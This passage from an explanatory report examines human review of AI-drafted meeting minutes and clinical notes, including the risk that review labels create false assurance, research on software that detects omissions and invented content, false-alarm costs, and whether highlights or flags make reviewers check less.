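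In about 28% of cases, the summary moved a participant's rating further than the reviews did, yet the participant ranked the reviews as more helpful. The reverse mistake occurred in only about 5% of cases. This analysis was exploratory, and "helpful" is not quite the same as "influential", but the imbalance is large. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports a related 2025 experiment with 1,601 Americans, in which AI-written arguments about public policy remained persuasive when labeled as AI-written.

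The summary also shifted people's opinion of a product more when they read it before the reviews (about 0.9 points on a five-point scale) than when they read it afterwards (0.4 points). Real summaries would probably have less effect, because the researchers had rewritten these to be strongly positive or strongly negative. But shoppers can at least read the reviews after the summary, whereas a member who missed the museum's meeting has only the minutes to read, unless the committee also shares the transcript.

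Invented detail may make this worse. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) points out that when an AI adds new content to a post, the post can seem more credible although nobody has verified anything, because readers can't tell where the addition came from. The invented deadline, "by 31 October", could do the same for the museum's minutes. It makes the committee look well organised and the secretary careful. Ruth actually said "before winter", which would have seemed vaguer.

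### Whether a review label can do harm

If the museum adds "Reviewed by a human" to its minutes, readers may stop asking questions they would have asked about an unreviewed AI draft. If the review caught few errors, readers could then act on more false statements than before, even though the minutes contain fewer of them.

The formula for residual errors can be extended to show when this would happen. Let *r*₀ be the share of errors that readers would act on without checking if they knew that nobody had reviewed the draft, and *r*₁ the share once they see the label. If the reviewer finds a share *d* of the *e* errors and adds none, the number that readers act on changes from *er*₀ to *e*(1 − *d*)*r*₁. Review with a label therefore does more good than harm only if

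*d* > 1 − *r*₀/*r*₁.

If the reviewer finds half the errors, the label would have to more than double unchecked reliance to outweigh the benefit of the review. The patients' survey gives a rough idea of whether that is plausible. If reliance rose in proportion to the share of people with "a lot" or "some" trust, from 43.4% to 74.7%, the reviewer would need to find at least 42% of the errors to offset the increase. If it rose in proportion to the share with "a lot" of trust, from 12.3% to 33.4%, the reviewer would need to find at least 63%, so finding half would not be enough.

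These thresholds are only illustrations, because how much people say they trust something is a poor guide to how they act, as the NASA researchers and the shoppers both showed. The calculation also assumes that a wary reader would have caught the error. That is reasonable for a suspicious deadline, which a reader can ask Ruth about. It is much less reasonable for an omission such as Daniel's vote, which even a wary reader would seldom catch, so extra trust does little extra harm there.

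The danger is greatest when the reviewer approves the draft unread, because *d* is then zero and any rise in reliance only does harm. Islam and colleagues describe a checkpoint that someone just clicks through as "the appearance of oversight without its substance". A reader can't detect this from the label, because the wording is the same whether Anna replayed the recording or approved the draft unread. In Prajod and colleagues' experiment, the notices credited a review to editors at a nonexistent outlet, and the researchers had not edited the mostly AI-written articles, except to shorten some.

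The main reply to this argument is that review, besides removing errors, also makes a named person answerable for the minutes and gives readers someone to tell about mistakes. Clearfield's note, for example, makes the City Clerk responsible. If Priya sees that the minutes assign her task to Tom, she can write to Anna, who can check the recording and issue a correction. A reviewer who expects such messages also has a reason to read carefully. Wang, Goyal and colleagues propose something similar for shopping sites, where customers and sellers could challenge a misleading summary and someone would compare it with the original reviews.

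This is a good reason to name the reviewer, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about false assurance. Someone has to notice an error before reporting it, and the people most likely to trust a label are those who weren't at the meeting. A correction may also come too late. The detailed notice in the news experiment included an address for reporting errors, but the researchers measured only trust, subscriptions and source-checking, not whether such an address leads to corrections.

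A more specific note could keep the benefits of accountability with less risk of false assurance. Anna might write that she checked the decisions, votes, dates and sums against the recording but did not check the summary of the discussion, and give her email address. The new staff member would then know which lines to rely on and whom to ask about the rest. Such a note might lower trust in the minutes overall, as the detailed notices did for news, but that would be appropriate if the discussion summary had not been checked.

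## Tests of tools that help reviewers find errors

A review label can do harm if the reviewer catches too few errors, so an organisation might buy software that points out likely ones. The software has an accuracy of its own, but it improves the released minutes only if the person using it corrects more errors. Suppose the tool flags a share *t* of the errors in a draft. The reviewer corrects a share *a* of the flagged errors and a share *u* of the unflagged ones. The reviewer's detection rate is then

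*d* = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*u*.

A tool with a high *t* helps little if reviewers ignore its flags, and it can make the review worse if they stop searching the rest of the draft. Most of the experiments below measured only the tool's performance.

### Why software overlooks omissions

In their paper on machine judges, Fox and colleagues tested whether a language model can tell that something is missing from a clinical note. For each consultation, a model listed the facts from the transcript alone, and other model calls checked the list. The team used the list to repair a reference note until it was complete, then removed, added or altered one fact in a copy so that it had exactly one known error. They built 500 pairs, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content.

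When the team tried to delete every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

Eight versions of an AI judge then compared the notes with the transcripts. The versions differed in whether they looked for missing content as well as unsupported content, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and whether they answered once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below its clean copy, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

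A real reviewer has no clean copy to compare with. When tested on single notes, the version that had scored best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones, hardly better than flagging at random. Two other versions flagged just over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones.

The likely reason is the same one that makes omissions slow for Anna to find: nothing in the text points to them.

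Results also depend on the model. With one ordinary prompt, a judge from Google's Gemini family flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and only 2% of the clean ones. It was still much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions.

### Checking a list of facts

Fox and colleagues had more success when they asked a separate question about each fact instead of asking "Is anything missing?"

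The museum's committee decides to close on Mondays from January. Daniel objects because schools visit on Mondays, and asks the secretary to minute the objection. Priya offers to write to the schools by 12 December. Tom agrees to change the sign on the gate, but nobody sets a date. The members also agree to review the closure in June. The software produces this draft:

> Discussion: The committee considered winter opening hours. Priya will write to the schools by 12 December.
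>
> Decisions and actions: The museum will close on Mondays from January. Tom will change the sign on the gate by 5 January.

A model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the draft. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades the rest by importance. The software then checks whether each fact is in the draft, and flags the draft if any critical fact is missing.

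| Fact from the transcript | Importance | In the draft? | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum will close on Mondays from January | Critical | Yes | No |
| Daniel objected because schools visit on Mondays | Critical | No | Yes |
| Priya will write to the schools by 12 December | Critical | Yes, under "Discussion" | No |
| Tom will change the sign on the gate | Critical | Yes | No |
| The committee will review the closure in June | Supporting | No | No |

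The method identifies Daniel's objection, so Anna knows what to look for. It doesn't flag the missing June review, because that fact has a lower grade. It also misses the invented deadline for Tom's sign, because it only checks whether the transcript's facts appear in the draft. An organisation would need a separate check for false statements.

In the full test, this method flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of clean notes. It caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical. Had it also flagged missing facts of supporting importance, detection would have risen to 59.0%, but it would have flagged 35.7% of clean notes, because a good note leaves out many lesser facts.

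The list accounted for only part of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave a judge the list but asked for one overall score, its success at telling flawed notes from clean ones rose from 0.57 to 0.63. When they asked for a separate answer for each fact, it reached 0.79. Averaging the answers into one score lost much of the information in them, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average.

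A cheaper version uses a single call to a model to do the listing and checking, then score the note out of 10. Fox and colleagues ran it three times and flagged a note if at least two of the scores were below 10. This caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes. They estimated that it cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the longer method. But the result is only a number, so Anna would learn that something might be missing, but not what.

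Some similar evidence comes from conversations outside medicine. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, GPT-5 was good at detecting missing content when it judged each turn of the dialogue separately, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less successful.

Both of Fox and colleagues' methods missed most omissions when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere. Of 57 such omissions, the longer method caught none and the single call caught four. In the same way, if Priya's task of writing to the schools is missing from the list of actions but appears under "Discussion", the software will find it in the draft and won't report an omission. A member who reads only the list of actions won't see the task. In the clinical notes, about 90% of the surviving repetitions were under a different heading from the deleted statement. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they have not tested this. For minutes,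 the software could check whether every task appears in the list of actions.

### The cost of false alarms

The test notes were unusually clean, because each flawed note was complete apart from one error. Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes from their census, all written by commercial ambient scribes. In the census, they had verified omissions in 87 of these notes and found no errors in the other 174.

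The last column below shows how often a flag would be right if 15.4% of drafts had an omission, as in the census, and the rest were clean.

| Method | Notes | Flagged, with omission | Flagged, apparently clean | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and check | Test notes | 24.6% | 2.7% | 62% |
| Single call | Test notes | 36.9% | 6.2% | 52% |
| List and check | Scribes' notes | 51.7% | 22.4% | 30% |
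| Single call | Scribes' notes | 85.1% | 44.2% | 26% |
| Single call, new threshold | Scribes' notes | 32.2% | 5.2% | 53% |

Both methods found more omissions in the scribes' notes, but at the original settings about seven in ten flags would be false alarms. The scribes' notes were less complete throughout, so the software found more facts missing from them. The false-alarm rates are upper limits, because the census could have missed omissions in the notes it cleared, which would make some of these flags correct.

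A new threshold for the single call restored a reasonable balance. An organisation would need a collection of its own carefully checked drafts to set a threshold for minutes. Fox and colleagues build evaluation tools commercially, so an independent test would also be useful.

The time a reviewer loses to a false alarm depends on how specific the flag is. If the flag names Daniel's objection, Anna can search the transcript for it in a minute or so, but if it is only a score of 8, she may have to go through the whole meeting. A false alarm can also make the minutes worse, for example if it leads Anna to add a remark that the committee's rules require her to leave out.

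Software can catch far more omissions if reviewers accept more flags. When Bedi and colleagues set the CARE software to miss few omissions, it caught about 89% of those in consultations and flagged 29% of the sentences in the transcript. For hospital records, it caught about 90% but flagged 62% of the sentences. At the 62% rate, a 9,070-word meeting with 15 words to a sentence would give Anna about 375 sentences to check. The number for minutes could be quite different, but if it were close to that, the software would save her little reading.

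### Software that corrects meeting summaries

Some tools are meant to fix the draft before a person sees it. Kirstein and colleagues tested this approach by having GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model than those now available, check each summary in their QMSum Mistake collection for each of their nine types of error. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to summaries with and without the error, so guessing would score 50%.

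When one copy of the model looked for every type of error at once and explained its reasoning, balanced accuracy averaged about 65%. With a separate copy for each type, balanced accuracy rose to 86%, and the share of errors missed fell from 30.0% to 3.4%. The score was lowest for invented or distorted content, at 72.3%, and was 90.4% for missing topics.

That last figure seems to contradict Fox and colleagues because it comes from an easier task. The model only had to flag that a summary left out some important topic, rather than find one missing fact in an otherwise complete document, and most of these very short summaries did leave one out. If Anna knew only that a draft omitted something, she would still have to work out that it was Daniel's vote.

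Another copy of GPT-4 then rewrote the faulty summaries using the first model's explanations. GPT-4 also ranked 20 versions of each summary, with 1 as the best.

| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Original faulty summary | 6.75 |
| New summary by GPT-4 | 4.84 |
| Rewritten from the transcript, without feedback | 4.82 |
| Rewritten from the transcript and the explanations | 4.74 |
| Human-written reference summary | 4.04 |
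| Rewritten from the explanations alone | 3.75 |

Adding the transcript to the explanations made the ranking worse, perhaps because the extra detail confused the model. But a model without the transcript can't check the first model's feedback. It may change a correct sentence that the first model wrongly reported as an error, and it will probably leave in place any error the first model missed.

The rankings agreed well with human judgements in a check, but they measure overall quality. Kirstein and colleagues did not count the errors left after rewriting or give the corrected summaries to human reviewers. The rewritten text might have fewer errors for Anna to find, or similar errors in smoother prose. An organisation that uses automatic correction should run it before Anna's review so that she sees every change.

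### Asking clinicians about possible omissions

A list of missing facts is most useful when it leaves out the trivial ones. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise important facts from clinicians' past choices. They took records from 5,000 hospital admissions, each with a clinician's summary, and labelled the sentences in each record that the summary reflected. The software learned to predict these labels for new records. It then picked the 100 sentences most likely to belong in a summary, and a language model checked which of them an AI-written summary had left out.

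Two clinicians independently judged the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries, as well as ten from a rival system that used a language model to determine what was important. They did not know which system had produced each candidate.

| Clinicians' verdict | *OmitEHR*, 250 candidates | Rival system, 250 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| At least one confirmed a meaningful omission | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
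| Both confirmed it | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |

The learned system gave clinicians more useful candidate omissions for the same amount of reading. In 24 of the 25 summaries, it found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed, compared with 12 for the other system. But both clinicians rejected an average of more than four of its ten candidates per summary.

These percentages measure how often a candidate was right, not what share of all omissions the software found. To measure that share, clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. The clinicians may also have agreed too readily because each candidate came with an AI-written explanation of its context. Lin and colleagues did not include deliberately unimportant candidates to test for this.

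A council with years of transcripts and approved minutes could train similar software on them. The software might learn that the council records votes against a motion but leaves out most of the discussion. It would also learn the council's bad habits. If past secretaries had often left out objections, the software might rank Daniel's vote as unimportant.

### Whether links and flags make people check less

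Several minute-taking tools link the draft to the transcript, and *Traceable Text* (2024) describes software that links individual phrases of a summary to their source. These links make checking faster, but they can make a wrong statement look well supported.

*HoT* (2025) found both effects in an experiment with 63 students, who checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions and had up to two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw answers in which the AI had highlighted the facts it used and the matching facts in the question, while the others saw the same answers without highlights.

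| Measure | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Students with highlights worked about 25% faster but accepted many more wrong answers. *HoT* points out that highlights could still improve overall accuracy in ordinary use, because most AI answers are right. Based on these figures, highlights would improve accuracy if fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong.

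But overall accuracy is a poor measure for minutes. Suppose a draft has 30 statements, three of them false. At the students' rates, a reviewer with highlights would accept an average of 1.4 false statements, compared with 0.8 without them, and would wrongly question 4.2 true ones instead of 5.7. Accuracy would rise even though more false statements reached the released minutes. The students were not checking summaries of meetings they had attended, so Anna might rely less on the highlights. She can also catch errors by opening each link and reading the passage.

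Flagging errors carries a different risk, that reviewers may check the flagged lines and skip the rest. Bedi and colleagues did not set out to measure this over-reliance and leave it for future work, but their results allow a rough test. CARE missed 43.3% of all omissions, and clinicians who could see its flags found about half of those (22.3% of all omissions). Clinicians working without flags found about half of all omissions.

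This suggests that the flags did not stop the clinicians from searching. The time they spent on each source sentence and the number of sentences they highlighted were also about the same with and without flags. However, the study was small, and the clinicians had been told to search the source. The omissions CARE missed may also have been easier for people to find than the ones it flagged. A secretary who has used the same tool for a year and has another meeting about to start may well be less thorough.

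A fairly small drop in a reviewer's care could cancel the benefit of a weak tool. Suppose Anna finds half of the omissions unaided. A tool then flags a quarter of them, and she corrects 90% of those. By the formula at the start of this section, her detection rate is 0.225 + 0.75*u*, where *u* is the share of unflagged omissions she finds. If the flags make her less careful and *u* falls below about 37%, she finds fewer omissions than she would without the tool.

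An organisation could test reviewers by occasionally planting an unflagged error in a draft and seeing whether they correct it, provided someone removes it before release. *Real-World Summarization* used a similar check on paid annotators. For each summary, it discarded 8 to 11 of the 30 judgements because the annotators who made them had failed a test with a very prominent invented statement.

A second reader could also catch what the first one missed. In Bedi and colleagues' study, the two best clinicians found 70% and 63% of omissions without flags. If two such readers checked the same draft and missed things independently, together they would find 89%. The real figure would probably be lower, because people tend to overlook the same inconspicuous points. Two readers may also disagree about what matters. In Lin and colleagues' study, both clinicians confirmed only about half of the omissions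 that at least one of them confirmed. Someone, probably Ruth as chair, would have to settle such disagreements.

Anna can reduce the risk of relying on flags by finishing her own check before she turns them on. If she finds half of the omissions by herself, the software flags a quarter of the rest, and she corrects 90% of those, her detection rate rises from 50% to about 61%. This takes longer than checking only the flagged lines, and a poor tool can still waste her time, but it won't make her first search less thorough.
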